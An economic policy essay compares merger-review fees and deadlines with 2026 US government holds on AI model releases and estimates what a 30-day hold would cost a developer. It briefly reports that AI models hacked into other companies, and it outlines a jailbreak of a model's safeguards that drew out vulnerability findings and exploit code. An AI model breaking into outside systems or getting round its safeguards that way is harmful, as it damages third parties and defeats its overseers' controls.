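The regulator does best with either no fee or one just large enough to make some buyers with harmful deals leave it out, which is about $250 million in the example. The regulator learns less from a larger fee, which also makes buyers fight harder.

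According to Choi and Wickelgren, having no fee tends to be better when harmful deals do little damage, or when the regulator can already identify nearly all of them from its evidence. A fee tends to be better when harmful deals do great damage and the evidence rarely makes good deals look suspicious. Companies are unlikely to choose the right fee themselves. The risk of a lawsuit falls as the fee rises, so buyers with good deals want to offer the largest fee they can.

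The two professors summarized a newer version of the paper in *How Reverse Breakup Fees Can Affect Antitrust Approval* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. They find that the signal works better when the buyer pays in stock, so a ban is less likely to help in those deals. When settlements are possible, a ban is never best if the regulator can commit to suing whenever a buyer rejects its divestiture offer, although very large fees still do harm. If the regulator can't make that commitment, the case for regulating fees is stronger.

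It is hard to tell from existing data whether regulators treat fees as a signal. Reverse fees are much more common in deals that drew a second request than in deals generally, but we would expect that if companies add them to deals they already think are risky.

A large fee may also be misleading, since a buyer can be confident either because its deal is harmless or because it expects the courts to be lenient. In the model these are nearly the same, because courts never block a good deal. In practice, a buyer with a harmful deal and a lenient court could offer a large fee at little risk.

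A large fee doesn't always make the buyer fight, either. AT&T owed more than 10% of the price if its purchase of T-Mobile failed, yet it gave up less than four months after the Justice Department sued. This is consistent with the model, because extra spending is worthwhile only if it improves the odds, and a buyer that expects to lose whatever it spends might as well pay the fee and stop.

### How a deadline shifts bargaining power

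An outside date can affect bargaining even without a reverse fee. In the invented deal, the highest earlier estimate of the buyer's cost for a month's delay was $83 million, roughly what another month of review costs in month 9.

The last outside date is the end of month 18. Suppose the review is about to run one month past it, and the target would then have a 40% chance of leaving. If it did, the buyer would lose its $1 billion gain and pay the $500 million fee. Crossing the deadline therefore adds an expected $600 million (40% of $1.5 billion) to the cost of that month.

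Suppose the regulator would approve the deal if the buyer sold some factories at a loss of $300 million. In month 9, the buyer might refuse and keep arguing, because two or three more months of delay would cost it less than the sale. Just before the deadline, the buyer should accept. By waiting, the regulator has gained a concession that costs the buyer $300 million.

The same delay therefore costs a company much more if it runs past a deadline, and the company will do more to avoid it as the date approaches. It might offer concessions, or it might resist harder by going to court or seeking political help. An AI developer could be in this position if a release hold seemed likely to run past a launch date it had promised customers.

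The regulator's advantage depends on whether the target would leave the deal. In the UnitedHealth case, both companies still wanted the merger, so the approaching deadline mainly helped Change Healthcare, which got better terms for staying.

Companies can also reduce the regulator's advantage by agreeing to a later outside date, or by offering remedies early, when the buyer can still risk turning down a demand for more. Since US agencies need a court to block a merger, the companies can also press for an early trial.

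### The fight over Paramount's trial date

On July 13, 2026, twelve states sued to stop Paramount's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery, 79 days before Paramount's ticking fee was due to start. On July 24, Paramount promised not to close until five days after a trial or June 1, 2027, whichever came first, according to *Paramount Agrees to Push Warner Bros. Merger* (Manfredi, 2026).

Paramount also gained from the agreement, which looked like a victory for the states. It replaced a separate hearing on an injunction with a single trial. *Did Paramount Really Delay Its Warner Bros. Takeover?* (Cheng and Manfredi, 2026) describes the agreement as a bet on a speedy trial and quotes Matthew Dolgin, a Morningstar analyst, who thought the case was unlikely to drag on beyond June. The June date also put pressure on the plaintiffs, because they would need a ruling or a new order by then to keep Paramount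 from closing.

The states and the Writers Guild then asked for the trial to start in April 2027, while the companies asked for November 2026, according to Law360's *AGs, WGA Want April Merger Trial, Paramount Wants Nov*. On August 4, the judge chose March 2, 2027 (Wulfsohn, 2026, *Paramount-Warner Bros Discovery antitrust trial date set*). The table uses the first day of the month for each proposed date.

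| Start of trial | Days after the complaint | Ticking fee built up by then |
|---|---|---|
| November 2026 (companies) | 111 | About $220 million |
| March 2, 2027 (judge) | 232 | About $1.05 billion |
| April 2027 (plaintiffs) | 262 | About $1.26 billion |

The two proposed trial dates were thus about $1 billion apart in ticking fees. The difference in Paramount's real costs was smaller, since a later closing would also have let it hold on to the purchase price for longer. Still, the judge chose a date much closer to the one the plaintiffs wanted. Stelter (2026), in *Paramount–Warner Bros. Discovery judge sets March 2027 trial date for antitrust fight*, called the decision another setback for Paramount, which had hoped to close that summer.

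One side had asked for a November trial and the other for an April trial, dates at opposite ends of the normal range. Courts would have decided the average federal merger case before an April trial began. A November trial would have needed a decision in about six weeks to match the faster of the two challenges filed in 2025.

The trial never took place. The states settled on September 21, and the judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, approved the settlement on September 30, after giving outside critics a short time to object. Grantham-Philips (2026), in *Judge approves Paramount's settlement with states over Warner buyout*, reports the main terms:

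- Paramount must release 30 films a year in theaters for two years and 32 a year for the next three. It has to produce or co-produce only half of them.
- It must spend at least $1.5 billion more on US film production over five years.
- For five years, it must negotiate separately over the cable channels that each company owned before the merger.
- It must pay $47.5 million toward training and career development for workers who lose their jobs because of the merger.

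Paramount had more reason to worry about the five months of ticking fees before the trial, and about losing the case, than about missing September 30 by a little. Losing could have meant paying the $7 billion reverse fee, while another week of talks would have cost about $48 million on an $81 billion purchase. Unlike an outside date, the start of a ticking fee doesn't let anyone leave the deal. The settlement's timing therefore doesn't show that the start of the fee forced Paramount to settle. In the *Proposed Consent Decree* (2026), the companies said they wanted to avoid "the further cost, delay, and uncertainty of litigation," but settlements often include language like this.

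The terms also don't look like those a desperate buyer would accept. David Ellison, Paramount's chief executive, had already been promoting a target of 30 films a year. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had said that the states would consider only "robust" structural remedies. They accepted mostly promises about conduct, even though they had got a trial date close to the one they wanted.

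Paula Blizzard, a lawyer for California, told the court that because the industry is changing, the terms would not last forever, and that forced sales or a blocked deal could lead to further acquisitions. The states may also have doubted that they would win, since the Justice Department had already cleared the merger. A costly delay gives the buyer a reason to concede, but a weaker one if it expects to win.

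### Standard General runs out of time

The outside date mattered more when Standard General, an investment firm, tried to buy Tegna, which owns local television stations. On February 22, 2022, the firm agreed to pay $24 a share in cash, or about $5.4 billion. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to approve the transfer of Tegna's broadcast licenses. The last outside date was May 22, 2023, 15 months after signing.

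The ticking fee rose as that date approached. It started after nine months at 5 cents a share per month, or 2.5% of the price a year, and increased in steps to 12.5 cents, or 6.25% a year, in the final month.

On February 24, 2023, the FCC's Media Bureau ordered a hearing before an administrative law judge. The bureau was concerned that the deal might raise prices for television viewers and lead to job cuts in local newsrooms. The order did not reject the deal, but only 87 days remained before the outside date, and hearings of this kind usually take much longer.

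Standard General argued that the order amounted to a refusal and unsuccessfully asked a federal appeals court to step in. The agreement ended on May 22, and Standard General owed Tegna a $136 million fee. The FCC never decided whether the deal was in the public interest.

At the highest ticking fee rate, a month's delay would have cost Standard General about $28 million, and only if the deal closed. Missing the outside date cost it almost five times as much in fees, and it also lost the company it was trying to buy. If the contract had allowed another year, Standard General could have gone through the hearing as one more stage of a long review.

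### Whether the companies have only themselves to blame

Regulators can fairly reply that the companies set the outside date and the ticking fee themselves, in a private contract, and that complicated deals take time to investigate. If an agency had to hurry whenever a contract was about to expire, companies could shorten their reviews by agreeing to early deadlines.

Good evidence supports this view. Many large deals have outside dates too early for an average in-depth review, and Paramount's ticking fee started only seven months after signing. Paramount agreed to that date to win the auction and could have offered Warner's shareholders something else, so the plaintiffs had a point when they said it took on the fee voluntarily.

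The argument is weaker for Tegna. Its contract allowed 15 months, and the companies learned only a year after signing that they would need a hearing. The FCC did have a complicated deal to examine, including station swaps with a company controlled by Apollo, an investment firm that was also helping to finance the purchase. But if the bureau had ordered the hearing six months earlier, the companies would have had almost nine months to complete it, or to negotiate changes that might have made it unnecessary.

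## How have AI developers responded to release holds so far?

In 2026, the US government held up new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Neither company had an equivalent of a merger's outside date or reverse fee. After the hold had begun, each had to work out with officials how long it would last and what would end it.

Bargaining over government review started earlier. By early May, Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let the government test new models before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Similar voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI had been in place since 2024. Officials wanted more because of Anthropic's Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company had refused to release it publicly.

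### Ninety days, fourteen or thirty

In May, the White House drafted an executive order on reviewing such models. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* prints it in full. Under the draft, a developer could ask the government whether its model was a "covered frontier model." The director of the National Security Agency would decide, using classified tests of the model's hacking ability. If the model qualified, the developer could give the government access for up to 90 days.

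The draft's 90 days end when the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners," which the developer and the government would choose together, not at public release, as news reports generally described it. The order the White House issued in June counts the days the same way. Public release typically comes after the partner phase, as Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out, so the public can wait longer than the stated limit. If the government took 30 days and the partners then had the model to themselves for three weeks, the public would wait 51 days.

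Some technology companies pushed for Trump's AI executive order to give the government 14 days of access to models before launch instead of 90, according to press reports cited by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. But OpenAI's lobbyist Chris Lehane broadly supported the order, Politico reported, according to The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*. A company that shows its models to officials weeks before launch, as OpenAI was about to do, has less to lose from a long window. An industry source said in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* that it was unclear whether a company that gave the US government 90 days of access could still share the model with allied countries that wanted to run their own tests.

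President Trump planned to sign the order on May 21 but called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand. He told reporters he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Accounts conflict over who changed his mind. The Washington Post credited last-minute calls from Elon Musk of xAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Musk replied that Trump spoke to him only after declining to sign, and Meta gave a similar account of Zuckerberg's call. Sacks's role is better established. He reportedly warned that a voluntary review could become mandatory and slow American companies down.

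The order Trump signed on June 2, after twelve more days of argument, set the limit at 30 days. A source in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* said Sacks had secured both the shorter period and a voluntary framework, while others had wanted a mandatory one. But the May draft was already voluntary, and the sentence ruling out mandatory licensing is identical in both versions. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) found only one other notable change, a formal role for the Commerce Secretary.

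Neither version let the government block a release. Developers that take part keep control over when they launch, according to *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm WilmerHale.

Merging companies bargain over the length of a review in a similar way when they negotiate a timing agreement with an agency. The 30-day limit is much closer to 14 days than to 90, but it reveals little about what a day of delay costs a developer, because the companies that wanted a shorter window didn't have to give up anything to get it. UnitedHealth, by contrast, had to pay for its extra time. Any company can decline the review, so it is also a little strange that companies fought over its length. One possible explanation, based on Sacks's warning, is that they doubted they would really be free to refuse.

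In *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026), legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein defended the draft even with its 90-day window. They argued that early access would let the government and its partners find and patch security flaws before attackers could use the model to exploit them. They conceded that a company that takes part ships later than one that doesn't, and that officials could favor some companies through their choice of partners.

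They also doubted that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests models, had enough resources. They cited policy analyst Neil Chilson, who pointed to a recent three-month period with six releases. At that pace, CAISI would have about six models under review at once if each review took 90 days, but only two if each took 30. Shorter reviews would, however, leave less time to test each model.

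They mainly argued that the government would otherwise improvise under pressure when something went wrong. The signed order gave agencies 60 days to set up a process, but the first hold came after ten days.

### Anthropic takes two models offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards against misuse and was meant for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

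At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a government directive under export control rules, which limit the technology that American companies may supply to foreigners. A US official confirmed that the directive came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. It could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone but kept its older models on sale.

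Anthropic said the directive did not explain the security concern in any detail. According to RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm, the reported reason was that Amazon had told the administration about a *jailbreak*, a way around a model's safeguards, and the White House worried that China could gain access to Mythos. Anthropic described the jailbreak as a way around Fable's safeguards. The two accounts are compatible, because someone who fully defeated those safeguards would have access to Mythos's abilities.

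Anthropic may have had a chance to avoid the order. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

Anthropic complied with the directive but disputed the grounds for it in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said that the jailbreak at issue essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws, and that the demonstration it had reviewed turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic also argued that no developer can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so applying this standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. It said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases,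 but through a transparent process set out in law.

Anthropic then spent two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Every other model Anthropic tried, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

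Anthropic changed Fable anyway. It trained a new classifier, an automated filter that checks requests and answers, to block the technique in more than 99% of cases. The new filter also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding. Anthropic reported that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos for a group of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day, 19 days after Anthropic had shut it off. Anthropic also made several promises about future models:

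- It will give the government earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and assign staff to work with the testers.
- It will tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and share the new safeguards it builds in response.
- It will provide computing power and dedicated teams for joint security research.
- It will work with the government and other developers on a common, voluntary standard.

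Merging companies offer remedies in much the same way. The filter resembles a small divestiture, since Anthropic gave up some of Fable's usefulness to get it back on the market. The other promises are more like the conduct terms in Paramount's settlement with the states. A buyer may sell factories to end a review even if it thinks the deal is harmless, so Anthropic's concessions don't show that the government was right about the risk.

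They don't show how costly the suspension was, either, because Anthropic had good reasons to settle quickly, whatever it was losing in sales. It had a weaker position than a merging company, since the export directive took effect immediately, without the court order that an antitrust agency would need. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove notes that open hostility with the administration could have got in the way.

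It is hard to judge how much the suspension improved security. If Anthropic's tests were sound, the new filter mostly blocks things an attacker could do with other models. But Anthropic chose those tests and wanted the suspension lifted, and the government has not published the evidence it relied on.

### OpenAI agrees to a staged release

For its first two weeks, the hold applied to only one firm. OpenAI was still selling GPT-5.5, which Anthropic had said could do what the jailbroken Fable did. Then the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners.

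Two White House offices made the request, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Office of the National Cyber Director. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes it as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source said GPT-5.6's "Mythos-like" capability prompted the request and officials wanted to be sure the safeguards were adequate.

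OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it gave about 20 companies a preview of GPT-5.6. It called the arrangement voluntary and said it had shared the partners' names with the government. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) describes a stricter process, in which the government had to approve each customer. OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for a month and knew it might have to stagger the release, but had not expected limits this severe.

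In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said it agreed because it thought this was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks" and because it wanted to help the administration develop a repeatable process for later releases. But it didn't want this kind of access process to become the long-term default, because that would keep the best tools from users who need them, including people defending computer systems. OpenAI also said GPT-5.6 had not crossed the critical level for hacking ability in the company's own safety framework.

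Anthropic's example probably mattered too. Two weeks earlier, the government had shown it could take a model off the market in an evening, so refusing a White House request must have looked risky.

Like OpenAI, Paramount gave up the right to go ahead immediately in the hope of a quicker final answer, in its case by agreeing to delay closing its merger. Paramount's promise had an end date, but OpenAI had only the government's support for a wider launch soon, provided that further testing raised no concerns.

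The wider launch came on July 9, 13 days after the preview began (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told employees he hoped for a delay of a couple of weeks. The request may have delayed the launch by less than 13 days, because OpenAI had two more weeks of human safety testing planned before general release (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*).

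| Model | How the hold began | Partial release | Wider access returned or began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Commerce Department directive on June 12 | None | July 1, after 19 days |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The same directive | More than 100 US organizations from June 26 | July 1, for its trusted partners |
| GPT-5.6 | White House request in late June | About 20 companies from June 26 | July 9, after 13 days of preview |

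Both developers accepted partial release, an option merging companies don't have in the same form. The nearest equivalent is selling some of the target's businesses to win approval, but the buyer loses those businesses permanently, while OpenAI gave up most of its customers for two weeks. In the meantime, OpenAI could earn some revenue and learn from the preview where its safeguards were blocking legitimate work. A partial hold should therefore cost a developer less than a full hold of the same length, although customers left off the list may have to compete with companies that are on it.

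### Objections to the June holds

Critics objected to how the government chose who could use the models. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Fortune that officials were turning existing legal powers into "a backdoor licensing regime." Without published criteria or a right of appeal, the government could favor one developer over another. Anthropic had some reason to fear this, because earlier in the year the Defense Department had designated it a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare.

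Sacks again argued that restrictions would make the United States lose its lead over China. This objection has some force on hacking. Two security evaluations found that Chinese systems had already caught up with the best American models in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*. If that is right, holding back an American model does less to hinder attackers but still keeps it from American defenders. The objection is stronger against a long ban than against a short test that finds a fixable flaw.

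Some technology executives wanted government involvement, but with clearer rules. Mark Pincus, an investor in both Anthropic and OpenAI, supported clear regulation but complained that companies couldn't build for "a moving target." Siméon Campos, who founded an AI startup, warned that developers may try to game fixed benchmarks. Anthropic, which had just gone through a hold that applied only to it, asked for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. It has an obvious interest in equal treatment, but that doesn't make the request unreasonable.

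### A framework that outsiders can't read

On August 4, White House staff met with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to go over the testing framework that the June order required. The White House did not plan to publish the framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Only companies in the process would see the details. Axios described the framework as complete, but Forlini wrote that it was unclear whether it was final.

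Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" and argued that the country can't regulate its most important technology with secret, voluntary rules. The June order made the hacking benchmark classified, so some secrecy was planned from the start. Publishing those tests could help developers game them, but the reason for keeping the timing rules secret is less clear.

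Merger waiting periods are public, so buyers, sellers and their lenders can write contracts around them. Developers inside the AI framework can also plan around its rules, but their customers and the developers that the White House didn't invite can't. Outsiders also can't check whether the government gives every developer the same terms, so they can't easily tell whether a hold applies to all developers or only one.

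The case for reviewing models had become stronger over the summer. In July, OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into another company, Hugging Face. Anthropic later confirmed that its own models had done something similar three times. These incidents show that the risk is real, but not that a government test before release would have prevented them. Developers also continued to offer the government early access. On July 21, Google said it had shared its 3.5 Flash Cyber model with the government before release.

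### Britain's testers go second

In September, the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. An official explained to Politico that the developers were American companies and that the administration wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

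Anthropic appeared to go along with this. It did not give its new Mythos 5.1 model to the British institute and released it only to a group of American organizations, while working with the government to widen access. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model. The institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before that model launched in June.

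The request created the problem that the industry source had raised in May, when the draft order still allowed 90 days. If American testers need 30 days and British testers need 20, testing takes 30 days when both work at the same time, but 50 if the British have to wait. Several authorities usually review a merger at once, so the companies wait only for the slowest. A developer can avoid the extra 20 days by launching before the British finish testing, but Britain then loses the chance to find problems before release.

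The administration later reversed the request, according to an October 11 Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). American developers could again give the institute early access.

### OpenAI's own delay and the September accord

In late September, OpenAI voluntarily held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, saying it "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Developers sometimes delay a model without any government hold, so the length of a hold can overstate the delay it causes. If a company would have spent three weeks fixing a model anyway, a four-week hold that runs at the same time adds only one week of delay.

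On September 29, six companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its subjects as internal controls, audits and board oversight, none of which is a waiting period. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and "police yourselves."

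The companies thus accepted more oversight in a form that does not have to delay a launch. Developers can accept an audit during normal operations more easily than a hold on a finished product. But an audit might not catch a dangerous ability before release, as the window in the June order was meant to do.

The accord may not stay voluntary. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering turning it into binding regulation, which is close to what Sacks had warned about in May. On October 9, Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

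## What would a 30-day hold cost a leading AI developer?

The June executive order lets the government examine a new model for up to 30 days, longer than either of that summer's holds. Suppose a leading developer had a model ready and its customers had to wait the full 30 days.

A developer waiting out a hold is in some ways like a buyer waiting to close a merger. It has already committed money to something it can't yet use. The delay costs it more if its advantage will expire on a fixed date, and a hold of known length is easier to plan around than an open-ended one.

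A buyer earns nothing from its target until the deal closes, but a developer under a hold keeps selling its older models, as Anthropic did in June.

A hold also has no counterparty, so the developer owes no ticking fee and collects no reverse break fee if the government never allows the release. It does lose sales, and some customers who switch to a rival during the hold may never come back.

So merger fees are a poor price list for holds, and the method from the drug voucher research suits them better.

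### Counting the cost in days of revenue

The developer's loss can be written as

*C* = *m* × *R* × (*a* × *T* + *b* × *W* + *s* × *D*)

*R* is revenue per day, and *m* is the share of lost revenue that would have been profit. The three products in the brackets are the ways a hold loses revenue:

- *a* × *T* is the new model's missing sales. *a* is the fraction by which the model would raise revenue, and *T* is the length of the hold in days.
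- *b* × *W* is the loss from a shorter lead. A model probably sells best while it is the best one available. *b* is the extra revenue it brings in during that time, and *W* is the number of days at the top that the hold removes.
- *s* × *D* is business lost to rivals. *s* is the share of existing revenue that leaves, and *D* is how many days it stays away.

The cost ranges are measured in days of revenue. If a new model would raise revenue by 10%, a 30-day hold costs three days of current revenue (0.10 × 30), not counting any revenue lost to rivals.

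Anthropic is the easiest example because it had to publish its accounts before selling shares. *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (2026), a summary of the filing by the Chinese financial outlet Caijing, gives revenue of $16.956 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about $184 million a day. During a 30-day hold, Anthropic would therefore go without about $0.28 billion if the new model would have added 5% to revenue, $0.55 billion if 10%, and $1.1 billion if 20%.

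Whether those sales are lost or only delayed depends on when the next model launches. If that date is fixed, the held model has 30 fewer days on the market, and the sales are lost. If the whole product line slips by a month, the developer makes the sales a month later and loses little more than a month's interest on them. The figures here treat the sales as lost, so they are high estimates.

The lost profit could also be smaller than the lost revenue. Computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic about 58% of its revenue in the third quarter, according to Caijing. Each dollar of missed sales would therefore reduce its profit by about 42 cents if it could avoid those costs, or by the whole dollar if it had already paid for computers that then sat idle. Idle computers seem unlikely, because Anthropic was short of capacity. *Anthropic's quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*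 (Deutscher, 2026) reports that it spent $5 billion in the quarter on capacity bought at short notice and at a premium. With one model on hold, it could have rented less or used the capacity to sell more of its other models.

### What a new model adds

The best public evidence on *a* comes from Ramp, which handles business spending and can see what its customers pay for AI. According to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, Fable 5 accounted for 11.4% of what businesses spent on Anthropic's models in the month after it came back on sale. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for 23% of spending on OpenAI's models.

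These shares overstate the added revenue, because some of the money would have gone to the same company's older models. Fable costs twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models did at the time. If customers would otherwise have run the same work on Opus, half of Fable's sales were added revenue, which raised Anthropic's total by about 6%. If none of the spending would have happened without Fable, the increase was about 13%. If customers had fixed AI budgets, there was no increase. By the same arithmetic, the upper limit for GPT-5.6 Sol is about 30%.

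Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, adds that the businesses in this sample are slightly more technical than usual, so Fable's true share was probably even lower.

The most capable model may not be the one that earns the most. Anthropic's Opus 5 is smaller and cheaper than Fable, the company's most capable model. Opus 5 went on sale in late July and had passed Fable in business spending by August 24, according to *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Hammond, 2026), a Financial Times article based partly on Ramp's data. A government worried about hacking would hold the most capable model, and in this case that would have cost Anthropic less than holding the cheaper one.

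### How long a lead lasts

Leads in AI are short. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many tests into a single score for each model. GPT-4 led the index for about a year, until February 2024. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since then, and that the median model has stayed on top for about seven weeks. If rivals kept to their own schedules, a 30-day hold would use up 30 of those roughly 49 days.

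For example, Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026, and about five weeks later Google introduced Gemini 4 Carbon, which beats it on multiple benchmarks, as Deutscher notes. If the government had held only Opus 5.5 for 30 days, Anthropic would have had about a week to sell it before Google's stronger model came out.

The lead may not be worth much, though. Epoch AI finds that the best score has been rising by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, 30 days of progress is about 1.2 points, which is less than the uncertainty in a typical score. Epoch's 90% range for Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, spans almost five points. Many customers would not notice a 1.2-point gap, and Fable's sales suggest that many won't pay for a larger one.

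### How fast customers move

Business customers can move quickly. In April 2026, the share of businesses on Ramp that paid for Anthropic's models rose 3.8 points to 34.4%, while OpenAI's share fell 2.9 points to 32.3%, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). OpenAI therefore lost a net 8% or so of its paying businesses on Ramp in a month when no government was holding back its models. These figures count businesses, not dollars, and a company can pay both developers, so OpenAI may have lost a smaller share of its revenue.

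Customers can also come back quickly. OpenAI's annualized revenue jumped 35% between the start of July and late August, after a sluggish first half, and Hammond's sources credit GPT-5.6. Kharazian told him that earlier trends had suggested Anthropic would dominate the market, but the opposite happened. If developers' fortunes change this often, one that loses customers during a hold may win them back with its next good model, which suggests the loss would last months rather than years.

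Even a temporary loss of customers could still be expensive, because AI customers are increasing their spending so fast. Anthropic reported *net revenue retention* of about 900%, meaning customers from a year earlier now spend about nine times as much. If a customer leaves for six months, the developer loses that growth as well as the customer's current spending.

### Three estimates

The next table applies the formula to a 30-day hold that affects only Anthropic. The percentages are assumptions informed by the evidence above. The largest assumed share of business lost to rivals, 5%, is smaller than the share of customers OpenAI lost in April.

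| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue the new model adds | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Extra while it leads | None | 5% | 10% |
| Existing business lost to rivals | 0.5% for 90 days | 2% for 180 days | 5% for 365 days |
| Missing sales of the new model | $276 million | $553 million | $1.11 billion |
| Loss from a shorter lead | None | $276 million | $553 million |
| Loss of existing business | $83 million | $663 million | $3.36 billion |
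| Total lost revenue | $359 million | $1.49 billion | $5.02 billion |
| Lost profit if Anthropic avoids costs equal to 58% of the lost revenue | $151 million | $627 million | $2.11 billion |

The loss of existing business causes most of the difference between the middle and high estimates, and it is also the figure with the least evidence behind it. Losing 1% of existing business for 300 days costs as much as losing, for 30 days, every sale of a model that adds 10% to revenue. If revenue kept growing by 47% a quarter, as it did in the third quarter, the cost in the middle column would rise from $663 million to about $1 billion.

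Even the high estimate of lost revenue is small compared with the company's value. Anthropic's shares closed their first day of trading on November 19 at a price that valued the company at $1.28 trillion, according to *Anthropic Revenue, ARR and Valuation Forecast, 2026 to 2027* (2026), a running estimate by the forecasting company FutureSearch. The lost revenue in the table equals 0.03%, 0.12% and 0.39% of that valuation.

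At Paramount's rate, a ticking fee on $1.28 trillion would be about $3.4 billion for 30 days, more than twice the middle estimate. A 5% reverse fee would be $64 billion. The ticking fee is so much larger than the middle estimate because it accrues on the whole purchase price, all of which the shareholders are waiting for, whereas a hold delays only what one model adds. If that were a tenth of the company's value, the same rate would give about $340 million, reasonably close to the $232 million of profit on the missing sales in the middle column. However, a model that adds a tenth of this quarter's revenue might not account for a tenth of the company's value.

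Ordinary business decisions can cost a developer as much as a hold. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters. That is slightly more than the lost sales in the middle estimate. FutureSearch notes that Anthropic is also cutting off customers who broke its usage policy, and that these customers brought in about 5% to 7% of this year's revenue. At the third quarter's pace, 5% of revenue is $3.4 billion a year.

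A hold can keep costing the developer money after it ends if the developer has to accept conditions. According to Kharazian, data retention rules imposed by the Trump administration have made businesses slower to adopt Fable. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026), a blogger's close reading of the prospectus, also lists Fable's data retention problems among the reasons for Anthropic's weaker third quarter. If conditions like these reduced what a new model adds to revenue from 10% to 9% for six months, the developer would lose 1.8 days of revenue, or about $330 million. That is more than half of what the 30-day delay itself costs in lost sales.

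### A common hold is cheaper for the developer

The middle estimate falls if every leading developer faces the same 30-day hold. The missing sales still come to $553 million. But rivals' next models also arrive 30 days later, so the held model spends as long at the top as it would without the rule, and the $276 million loss from a shorter lead disappears. Customers also have less reason to leave, since rivals can't offer them a newer model any sooner.

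Customers could still go to a developer outside the rule, most likely one that makes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. A 30-day hold on every developer under the rule would shorten the closed models' lead to three months for as long as the rule applied.

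Few businesses seem ready to make this switch. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that 6.4% of the businesses on Ramp that buy AI used platforms that provide open models in August, up from 6.1% in July. These platforms also sell access to closed models, so the share using open models is probably lower. If a tenth of the business that would have left under a single-firm hold goes to outside developers, the loss to rivals falls from $663 million to $66 million, and the total falls from $1.49 billion to about $620 million.

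On these assumptions, almost 60% of the cost of a single-firm hold comes from competition. Ridley and Régnier attributed only about a third of a drug voucher's value to taking sales from competitors. A higher share for AI is plausible because a business can change its AI supplier more easily than a patient can change drugs. But the estimate depends on the assumed 2%, and the share would be lower if customers were more loyal than assumed.

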